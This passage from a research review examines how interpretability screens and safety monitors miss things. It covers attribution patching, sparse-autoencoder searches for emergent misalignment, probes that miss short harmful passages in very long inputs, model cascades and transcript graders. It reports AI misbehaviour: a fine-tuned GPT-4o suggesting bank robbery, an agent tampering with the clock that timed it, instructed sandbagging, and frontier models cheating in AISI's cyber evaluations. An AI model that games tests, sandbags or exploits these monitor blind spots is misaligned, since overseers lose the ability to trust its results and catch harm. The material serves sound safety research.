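Accuracy also varies between models that do similar work. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied both kinds of patching to two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They altered the instructions, such as by replacing "left" with "right", and measured how the change affected each layer of the part that generates movements. The attribution patching estimates closely tracked real patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Kramár and colleagues were less confident in the method for whole layers than for small units, but unit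 size can't explain this difference because Wulff and Cangelosi patched whole layers in both models. They used real patching to check the layers that attribution patching had pointed to, so their result is better evidence about the reliability of high scores than of low ones.

### Why checking the top of the list doesn't find the misses

Patching only the components with the largest estimated effects can identify false positives among them, but it misses a component with an estimated effect of 0.01 and a real effect of 0.5. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons, such a neuron might rank 9,000th. A team would miss it whether they patched the top 256 neurons or the top 2,560.

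Errors measured on the highest-scoring components may not help a team correct its other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tried such a correction in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They patched the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, took the median error, and added it to the estimates of all the neurons they hadn't patched. This increased the average error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on two of the three Gemma tasks.

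Their own method, GUIDED-AP, spends part of the budget on components with low scores. For a single prompt it works as follows:

1. Sort the neurons in a layer by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch a random sample of eight neurons from each group, 64 in all, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median of those 64 errors to the estimate of every neuron that remains unpatched.
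4. Spend the remaining 192 patching runs on the neurons with the largest original estimates.

The method relies on the errors within a prompt tending to have the same sign. If most estimates are too low by about 0.002, adding 0.002 to all of them brings most of them closer to their true values. Using the median keeps a few extreme errors from skewing this adjustment.

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDED-AP with a baseline that spent the same computing time patching the neurons with the largest estimates. Across three tasks, GUIDED-AP's average error was 17–26% lower on Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% lower on Qwen3-14B and 14–18% lower on Qwen3-32B. Whether it saved computing time depended on the task. The baseline had to patch 2,416 neurons per layer to reduce the error on Gemma's names task to 1% of the total effect, which took 7.9 times as long as GUIDED-AP. On a grammar task, patching 32 neurons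 was enough, and the baseline was faster.

The researchers also tested the Hessian correction on Gemma, applying it to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. It was slower than GUIDED-AP and left a larger error on all three tasks. Because the test excluded neurons with small estimates, where the reliability score would be most useful, it could not show whether the correction would recover any of them.

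### Average error and recall

Zhang and colleagues report that, on single prompts, GUIDED-AP and the baseline both had nearly perfect recall of the ten largest effects, so the lower average error did not mean that GUIDED-AP found more of the important neurons. Recall was this high because both methods had about 25 patching runs for each neuron they needed to find.

GUIDED-AP would be unlikely to help even if the baseline had missed some neurons. Step 3 adds the same number to every unpatched estimate, so their order stays the same, except that some positive and negative effects may swap places when the team ranks them by absolute size. If a neuron has an estimate of 0.000 but a real effect of 0.5, its estimate rises to 0.002, as do those of thousands of neurons whose real effects are tiny. The random sample probably won't contain that neuron. If a layer of 14,336 neurons has ten such misses,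 a sample of 64 has about a 4% chance of including at least one, and taking the median would discard its error as an outlier. The sample can reveal a bias that most estimates share, but finding rare, large misses requires another method, such as the reliability score or the random-subset diagnostic.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that learns from earlier prompts. They used 1,600 patching runs on a set of calibration prompts to calculate the average error in the estimated effect of each attention head they patched, then used that error to correct the estimate of the head's average effect on new prompts. This reduced the error in the estimated averages by 75–79% for factual statements in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the names task in one of them.

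The calibration runs also patched the heads with the largest estimates first. For factual statements, they covered only 13–18% of the heads, and the others kept their original scores. A head that consistently scores near zero by mistake would probably never be patched during calibration, so its error would remain on every later prompt.

Correcting the averages did not clearly improve recall. The researchers also used the calibration data to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt. This usually left recall unchanged, but with 16 patching runs per prompt, recall fell by 3 to 7 percentage points in some settings on the names task. One variant, which learned from estimates of curvature instead of real patching, reduced the average error by 11% but lowered recall of the top ten heads from 99.2% to 97.0%. A team that wants accurate effect sizes for the whole model might accept that trade,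 but the variant is a worse screen for finding which heads to examine.

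## Which features and joint effects do the usual screens overlook?

A screen that ranks latents by how much their activity changed can overlook a latent that causes a behaviour without changing much. OpenAI used such a screen to search for the cause of emergent misalignment, and two of the researchers later criticised the screen for this reason.

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset. If the dataset consists of bad advice on one subject, the model may start giving malicious answers on others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

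The researchers had a sparse autoencoder that splits the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer into about 2.1 million latents. They could test a latent by steering, which meant adding its direction to the model's activations, collecting answers to 44 questions and having another model grade them for malice. Even one answer per question would have come to 92 million answers for the whole set, so they narrowed it down first:

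1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and calculate each latent's average activation in both.
2. Rank the latents by how much they rose, averaged over nine fine-tuned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these at one fixed strength, and keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
4. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, and use the highest one that keeps the model's incoherence score at or below 10%.

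This produced ten latents. Adding them made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The strongest, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters.

A latent's rank was only a rough guide to its importance. The ten causal latents ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd, so a cut-off of 100 would have kept four. The researchers steered with only the top 1,000 latents in this search, so there may be more causes among those ranked lower.

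The ranking also depends on the text used in step 1. When Wang and colleagues used the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000, although the toxic persona latent stayed in the top 100. This matters for an auditor who doesn't know what misbehaviour to look for and so has no suitable test questions. The researchers describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew the behaviour, a model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough for the harmful changes to stand out.

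### Ranking latents by attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents whose activity differs most between two models need not cause the behaviour being studied, so a search that selects latents this way may miss the most important ones. For example, training on bad car advice might greatly increase the activity of a latent for engine parts that has no influence on malice. The search also requires two closely related models, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't.

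Their replacement needs only one model, as long as it misbehaves some of the time. They collect a bad and a good completion of the same prompt and use attribution, the gradient-based estimate behind attribution patching, to find the latents that favoured the bad one. For latent i at token t of the prompt, the score for one completion is

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction, aₜ is the layer's activation at token t, and ā is the layer's average activation over many prompts. The second factor measures how far the latent is above its average. The term gₜ is the gradient of the completion's loss, and a lower loss means a more likely completion. A positive score means returning the latent to its average would make the completion less likely.

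The researchers average the scores over the prompt's tokens, once for the bad completion C and once for the good completion C′, and take the difference:

Δᵢ = meanₜ δᵢ,ₜ(C) − meanₜ δᵢ,ₜ(C′)

They then average Δᵢ over all pairs of completions and rank the latents by the result. Suppose a latent is 3 units above its average, and the gradient along its direction is −0.020 for the bad completion and −0.005 for the good one. Its scores are 0.060 and 0.015, a difference of 0.045. A latent that helps the model write fluent English might also be 3 units above its average but have a gradient of −0.050 for both completions. It would score 0.150 on both, so the difference would be zero.

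Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two models. They sampled 35 pairs of completions from a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from one that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they listed the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and the 100 with the largest difference in activation, and steered with all of them. The attribution list had more latents that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and its latents had a larger effect on average.

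The same latent topped both attribution lists. Steering with it makes the model's writing aggressive and inflammatory, so the researchers call it "provocative". It had the strongest effect of any latent on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

The comparison is good evidence that attribution puts more real causes in the first 100 places than the activation ranking does. It doesn't measure the recall of either method. Apart from some random latents used to estimate chance effects, the researchers steered with at most 200 of about two million latents per model. The provocative latent is the strongest of those 200, but a stronger one could be missing from both lists. The cut-off may also have disadvantaged the activation ranking, since six of the ten latents in the original search ranked below 100th place.

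*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also provides evidence for using attribution. It selected latents by a regression coefficient, which measures statistical association, and then steered with those latents. Attribution predicted the effects of steering, but the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large and had the wrong sign in 21–50% of cases.

Attribution can still miss causes, both because first-order estimates are sometimes wrong and because the scores depend on the chosen prompts. A latent that is at its average level on those prompts scores zero, even if it could strongly affect the answer. For example, if a model misbehaves only when it reads a certain phrase, and none of the prompts contains that phrase, attribution will miss the latent that responds to it.

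### The latents that fell

The original search ranked latents by how much their activation rose, so those that fell most came last. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, covers the 1,000 latents that fell most. Reactivating some of them made misaligned models behave well again. The most effective was the one that had fallen most, an "assistant persona" latent that activates on explanatory writing and at the start of the assistant's reply. Restoring it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model.

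Many of the best of these latents had little effect when the researchers suppressed them in the original model, which stayed fairly well aligned. Step 3 of the original search kept only latents that could make that model misaligned, so it would probably have rejected these even if the search had looked at both ends of the ranking. Finding protective latents requires a different test of whether restoring them repairs a model that has already become misaligned.

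The ten strongest latents in the follow-up ranked 1st, 66th, 75th, 135th, 249th, 278th, 348th, 505th, 860th and 950th from the bottom. The last is so close to the cut-off that others probably lie beyond it. If the first search had taken the 500 latents that rose most and the 500 that fell most, it would have included 16 of the 20 latents named in the two studies, instead of ten, with the same number of steering tests.

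The attribution formula can give a high score to a protective latent, one that makes the bad completion less likely when raised. If the latent's activation has fallen below its average, the formula multiplies two negative numbers and the score is positive. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested their latents by suppressing them in the misaligned model or activating them in an aligned one, and both tests push a protective latent in the wrong direction.

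### When either component is enough

One-at-a-time tests fail when two components can each do the same job. Suppose a model gives the right answer if component A or component B is active, and both are active on the clean prompt:

| Components removed | Right answer? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A | Yes |
| B | Yes |
| A and B | No |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing because the other is still active. Both therefore score zero, although the answer depends entirely on the pair. Activation patching also gives both a score of zero, so replacing the gradient estimate with this more accurate method doesn't help.

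This arrangement is called an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that researchers can find both components by reversing the experiment. Researchers start with the reference prompt, on which A and B are both inactive, and insert the clean activation of one component at a time. Either one restores the answer. The reversed experiment fails for an AND gate, where the model needs both components, because inserting only one doesn't restore the answer. Ordinary patching works for an AND gate because removing either component breaks the behaviour.

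Testing every combination would also work, but it would take too many runs. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The 2.1 million latents in OpenAI's search form about 2.2 trillion pairs.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use both ordinary and reversed patching to look for circuits, the networks of connections that produce a particular behaviour. They label a connection as part of an AND gate if only ordinary patching finds it, and as part of an OR gate if only reversed patching does. If both find it, they treat its contribution as simply adding to the others.

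On three tasks in GPT-2, removing a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than removing one of the same size found by ordinary patching alone. This suggests that the combined search found connections that ordinary patching missed. The gap was widest for gradient-based search, which, according to the researchers' analysis, finds neither input to an OR gate. A search that permanently removes connections as it goes will find one input, because removing either makes the other essential. Which one it finds depends on the order of the search.

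The labels are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. Gradients may also be a poor choice for the reversed search, since Kramár and colleagues found that gradient estimates were notably worse in that direction on the drink task.

### Backup components

Some attention heads in GPT-2 work much like an OR gate. In the task where John gives a drink to Mary, three main heads help the model write the right name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

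Backups make the main components look less important than they are, but usually don't hide them completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result from *The Hydra Effect* (2023), where backups made up for about 70% of a lost component's effect. The remaining 30% may be enough for a screen to detect the component, depending on the threshold. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found that compensation was common across model sizes and families but incomplete.

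The backups themselves are harder to find. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a component that does nothing, so no score calculated from these measurements can distinguish the two. In GPT-2, single removal ranked a real backup above another head 60% of the time and the best gradient method 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

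Their own method measures each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranks heads by the increase. A backup whose effect grows from 0.01 to 0.40 scores 0.39, while a head with an effect of 0.50 both times scores zero. The method requires two runs per candidate and ranked backups above other heads 94% of the time. Its average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.56 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.10 for the best gradient method.

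The method requires researchers to know the main heads already, so it won't find their backups if the first screen misses those heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, no better than guessing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. They argue that a compensating component already responds to the main component's signal in the intact model, usually by working against it. To test this, they changed the strength λ of the signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). A later component's contribution to the answer roughly followed a straight line:

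E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution when the signal is absent, and γ is the effect of the signal. Across four models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of these, γ was negative, so the component's contribution rose as the signal weakened.

If this account is right, a screen that keeps components with negative effects could find many backups in the intact model. It would still miss some, such as a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, which would appear dormant because it contributes nothing at normal signal strength and 0.5 once the signal is gone. The model's weights could also help identify backups, since the size of γ had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how closely a component's input weights matched the main component's output. Researchers can calculate this match without running the model, but this too requires knowing the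 main component.

Some behaviours may have no substantial backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the circuits that four models use for the concept of being alive, then repeats the search on the remaining connections. The second search found almost nothing, though it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

### Whether the effects of latents add up

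If the effects of latents added up, researchers could predict the effect of any combination from each latent's separate score. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active latents on each prompt, removed random subsets and measured the output. They then fitted a formula that assigns each latent a number and sums the numbers of the latents that remain. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the formula's ranking of new subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the measured ranking. Adding a term for every pair of latents raised this to 0.996.

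Steering was less predictable. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, the correlation was only 0.587 for the simple formula and 0.779 when it included pairs. Researchers steering with several latents at once therefore need to test the combination.

The 0.978 figure is also weaker support for one-at-a-time tests than it seems, because Ma and colleagues estimated each latent's number from subsets missing about half of the 16 latents. In the OR gate, A changes the output only when B is absent, so averaging over random halves gives A an effect of 0.5, whereas removing A alone gives zero. The random-subset diagnostic of Kramár and colleagues would do little better than removing A alone, because it patches only 1–3% of components at a time. B would rarely be missing along with A, so A's estimated effect would be only 0.01–0.03.

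### Features missing from the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the set of latents it learns, acts as a screen before any ranking begins. If the model uses a feature that has no latent, no later stage can select that feature. If r₀ is the share of relevant features that the dictionary represents, the recall of the whole search is r₀ × r₁ × r₂, which can't exceed r₀.

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers estimate r₀ with artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, on data generated from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the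 most common.

The share of features a TopK autoencoder recovers depends heavily on how common the features are. When all 3,200 were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so we can't conclude that the TopK dictionary Wang and colleagues used lacks 57% of GPT-4o's features. The loss of rare features is more worrying for safety work, because a concept behind a rare but dangerous behaviour may also be rare in the training data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from bird photographs, where very few birds had purple underparts and the autoencoder learned no latent for them.

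Dictionaries may also be too small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a test with 16,384 known features. They recommend giving autoencoders only 4,096 latents, because they think real dictionaries always have fewer latents than the model has features. If each latent represents one feature, r₀ can't exceed 25% in this test.

The usual quality scores don't reveal these gaps. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping important parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Researchers often call what an autoencoder fails to capture "dark matter", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they use the name for several quantities. One is the share of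 variation left unexplained, which is a poor guide to r₀. In the artificial data, this share was about 29% for all four autoencoders, whether they recovered 7% of the features or 43%.

Even two dictionaries for the same model can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. A search that uses one dictionary could therefore miss candidates that appear in another.

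The practical loss may be smaller than that figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents that fail to reappear in a new training run tend to have weak individual effects, and that most of them respond to uncommon surface patterns in text. Different runs often divide the same small group of directions into different latents. Such a group could still have a large joint effect, which steering with one latent at a time would underestimate.

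The screens may also miss features that appear only during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, expecting the important features to exist before fine-tuning. A feature that appeared later might have no latent of its own, and then neither the activation ranking nor attribution could list it. They warn that longer fine-tuning may require other tools, because it could change the model's internal representations more.

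## What do cheap monitors and transcript graders pass over?

Cheap monitors miss the most when inputs differ from their training examples. One simple probe caught 86% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but less than 1% when the requests were inside very long inputs.

A probe reuses the activations that the model computes anyway. For every token of a prompt, each layer produces a list of them, x. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the products, written w·x. For a prompt of n tokens, the simplest version averages the results and adds a constant b:

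score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b

Researchers find w and b by training on labelled prompts, and the monitor flags any prompt that scores above the threshold.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report that language models of similar accuracy take around a million times as much computation as a probe. Neither figure includes the computation for the monitored model, which the developer runs anyway.

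### Short harmful passages in long inputs

In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that turned into attacks. They left out very long inputs because these made training 22 times as expensive. They tested the probes on new short attacks (under 10,000 tokens), new conversations, and harmful requests placed among large amounts of ordinary code. Harmless inputs built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

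These are the false-negative rates, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the large language model, for comparison:

| Monitor | Short attacks | Very long inputs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Plain attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The three probes are within about five percentage points of each other on short attacks, so a team that tested only on those would miss the gap on long inputs. Only 436 of the 2,147 long attacks had no overlap with the training data, so the long-input figures come from a few hundred cases at most, but that is enough to distinguish 99% from 3%.

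Averaging causes the loss. Suppose a probe flags a prompt if its average token score is above zero. A harmful passage in the prompt is 100 tokens long, and each of its tokens scores +5, while every other token in the prompt scores −2.

- In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (100 × 5 − 100 × 2)/200 = 1.5, and the probe flags it.
- In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −1.999, almost exactly what a harmless prompt would score.

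The passage itself scores +5 per token both times, but in the long prompt 899,900 other tokens outweigh it.

An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but this helps only up to a point because the weights must sum to one. If every harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful passage holds 99.9% of the weight in the short prompt but only 10% in the long one. The long prompt then scores 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3, so the probe still misses it.

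Taking the maximum solves this, since the highest-scoring token is at +5 however long the prompt is. But a long input also gives harmless tokens many more chances to score highly by accident. One probe that added up 20 separate maxima caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The selected probe compromises by taking a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and using the highest average as its score. A window inside the harmful passage still scores +5. If all ten tokens count equally, a window with one harmless token at +8 and nine at −2 scores only −1. This probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs.

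Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long inputs, which took more compute, and its miss rate on those inputs was 1.34%. The plain attention probe therefore failed because its training data lacked long inputs. Combining token scores differently also repaired the failure, with less compute than training on long inputs.

Taking the maximum over tokens is not always better. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm. Probes that combined all the tokens did best overall, ahead of those that took a maximum. This is probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a request for an attack can fit in one sentence. Even so, the researchers noticed that high-stakes content sometimes scored lower when it came with everyday content.

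No monitor in the Gemini study was best on every kind of input. The selected probe missed a quarter of the attacks spread over a conversation, about twice as many as Flash did. A linear probe with a moving average missed only 5% of them but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A developer can limit these losses by sending the cases a probe is unsure about to a language model. Three studies report large savings from this, but none reports the recall of the screen at the settings the cascade uses:

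| Study | Share sent on | Saving | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | About 8% | About 50 times, against Flash on everything | Weighted error of the cascade, misses of the probe alone |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 10–100%, as the budget allows | 2–3 times, for equal accuracy | Overall ranking quality |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 5.5% | About 40 times, against one classifier on everything | Successful attacks on the whole system |

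The best Gemini cascade had a lower test error than either the selected probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%). The share of cases sent to Flash is 8% in the main results but about 3% in an appendix, and the lower figure fits the fiftyfold saving better. For a probe, the wide 95% error bars show how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best. Most of that uncertainty also applies to the cascade because the probe decides most cases by itself.

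A cascade could also lower its test error while missing more attacks, because the error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. Kramár and colleagues say the cascade has a lower false-negative rate than the language model, but they plot the weighted error. Working out the screen's recall would require the number of attacks that scored below the lower threshold. That number could matter a great deal with a weaker probe. Flash catches 94% of long attacks when it receives them, but an averaging linear probe would pass very few of them on, unless the lower threshold was so low that most harmless traffic went to Flash as well.

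McKenzie and colleagues rank conversations by probe score, send those closest to the median to a language model, and average the two scores. The rest keep the probe's score. When the second stage was a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, sending it 40% of the conversations worked as well as sending it all of them. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random high-stakes conversation scores higher than a random ordinary one. AUROC combines results across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many high-stakes conversations the second stage never saw. They do report recall for the probe alone. When it could flag only 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

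Choosing cases near the median also depends on the make-up of the test data. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was close to the boundary between the two groups. If only one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary ones, and this rule would miss the doubtful cases near the top of the ranking. A developer would have to centre the band somewhere else.

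Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built their system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In their first cascade, a small classifier read all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a larger one. Costs fell by a factor of 5.4, but a newer version of the larger classifier accounted for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade and other changes. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining cost because it ran on all traffic. Replacing it with a probe cut costs by another factor of eight.

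The researchers say only that they set the small classifier's threshold to flag "the vast majority" of attacks from earlier red-teaming. They then tested the whole system, and red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the version with the probe, compared with five in 569,000 against the first cascade. One success is too few to show the newer system is safer, and the count doesn't separate attacks the probe missed from those the classifier wrongly cleared.

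The closest figure to a recall estimate comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, in which attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time with the probe as the only safeguard. The probe's threshold in that test was so strict that it flagged only 0.1% of ordinary chats. It should miss fewer attacks in the cascade, where it flags 5.5% of traffic. But the researchers cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about inputs as long as those in the Gemini study. The probe may handle such long inputs better than an averaging probe would, because it smooths its score over recent tokens and can flag a conversation at any point.

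They also found that the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's therefore works well, but only on exchanges that reach the second stage.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build the cascade into a single probe. The monitor first estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful with a linear probe and stops if the estimate is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, it adds a term based on products of pairs of activations, then one based on products of three, and so on until the estimate is clear or the terms run out. This performed about as well as using every term on every prompt and took little more computation than a linear probe. However, all the terms use the same activations, averaged over the whole prompt, so the later terms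 are unlikely to detect a short harmful passage that the averaging has diluted.

### Kinds of attack that training left out

A cascade of this sort helps only if the first stage is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) found that trained detectors can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar attacks. They studied requests sent to websites, not conversations with AI models. For each of seven attack families, they trained the detectors and set thresholds without any examples from that family. Each detector could send 5% of harmless requests to the next stage.

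The biggest losses were on path traversal, a common family of attacks on a server's files. The table compares how much of it three detectors sent on when the family was in their training data and when it wasn't:

| Detector | Family known | Family left out |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, a fine-tuned decision model | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| A model that counts short strings of characters | 97.3% | 2.1% |

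Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data. Every run sent on at least 98.4% of the familiar attacks, but the share of unfamiliar attacks sent on ranged from 50% to 81%. A team that tested only on familiar attacks couldn't tell the good runs from the bad ones. ModernBERT also gave 37–60% of the unfamiliar attacks a probability below 5%, so a two-threshold design would probably dismiss many of them as clearly harmless. The loss varied widely between attack families, and ModernBERT sent on 98% of the attacks from two other families it had never seen.

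The researchers then used these detectors as the first stage of a cascade. The second stage was Jev, the classifier that Rao and Callison-Burch tested as a grader, which Kisielewicz and colleagues used without training it on any of the attacks. The first stage passed the 20% of traffic it found most suspicious to Jev:

| First stage | Unfamiliar path traversal sent on |
|---|---|
| None, Jev reads everything | 99% |
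| Hand-written rules | 97% |
| ModernBERT | 79% |
| Character-string model | 19% |

Almost all of the loss comes from the first stage, because Jev sends on nearly every one of these attacks that reaches it. With the hand-written rules, which look like the best choice for these attacks, the cascade sent on at least 89% of every family. It sent on only 73% of 423 recent real-world exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone. The cascade did worst on attacks that bypass a login, sending on 29% of them. The rules gave 80% of these attacks a suspicion score of zero, the same as most harmless traffic, so the scores could not rank them above that traffic.

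Jev's results may somewhat overstate its ability. Its developer doesn't disclose its training data, which could include these well-known attacks, though Jev did send on all nine exploits that became public after its release. It also sent on 37% of "benign twins", which are copies of exploit requests with the attack replaced by a legitimate value, so part of its success on recent exploits came from the general look of the requests.

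The percentages don't carry over to AI safety, where nobody knows how large the equivalent loss is. But the same cause could affect any probe or classifier trained on known examples, because that training doesn't ensure that it will classify an unfamiliar kind of harm correctly. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from a new setting noticeably improved their probes, but a developer can do this only after someone has found such examples.

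### Models that read evaluation transcripts

Evaluators also use language models to read transcripts of test runs and pick out a few for people to check. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes one case study that covered 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long.

METR's *MALT* (2025) is a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents doing software and research tasks, made to measure how well such graders work. METR was mainly interested in reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way to get a good score) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Its staff looked for reward hacking by checking suspicious scores, searching for keywords and running an automated classifier, and people then reviewed every case. METR found no natural examples of serious sandbagging,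 so it instructed models to produce some.

People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, or about 25%. Of these, 1,676 showed some behaviour of interest and 1,014 were harmless. All but about 170 of the 1,676 came from models that METR had told to misbehave.

METR presumes that the other 8,229 transcripts are harmless, but estimates from the reviewed ones that about 6% of those labels are wrong. That is roughly 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of natural cases METR found. The estimate is rough because the reviewed transcripts weren't a random sample, and many of the errors may be minor, such as an agent giving up early. Still, it suggests that searching by score and keyword misses many cases, even when people confirm everything it finds.

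METR tested the graders only on the reviewed transcripts. It judged that its staff could handle false alarms on 5% of harmless runs. With that many false alarms, the best graders caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. At those rates, if 100 runs in a batch of 10,000 contained reward hacking, people would read 582 transcripts, and 13 cases would remain among the 9,418 unread ones.

These miss rates of 13% and 22% would probably be higher in real use. The reward-hacking test has only about 100 positive examples, all found by METR through other means, so it excludes cases that both people and graders miss. The sandbagging examples are often obvious because the models were following instructions. METR warns that the results may overstate how well graders would do against subtler behaviour.

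Graders have missed some obvious cases of reward hacking. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, tampered with the clock that measured its speed. The grader, o4-mini, gave the transcript 0 out of 10 for reward hacking, with the explanation that the agent had made only valid improvements. During its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also found several obvious cases that its graders had not flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging often can't recover such cases, because graders rarely give scores between 0 and 10. If most harmless transcripts also score 0, reviewers would have to read all of them to include the missed one.

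Hiding the agent's written reasoning from the graders made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect. An agent that imitates a weaker model may leave no sign in any single transcript, in which case a human reader would miss it too. METR suggests looking for unexpected patterns in performance across many tasks.

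### Cheating in AISI's evaluations

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, used a grader to look for actions that broke the rules of cybersecurity tests. The grader read each model's reasoning and actions and labelled both whole runs and single steps. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models that AISI tested cheated at least some of the time, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs.

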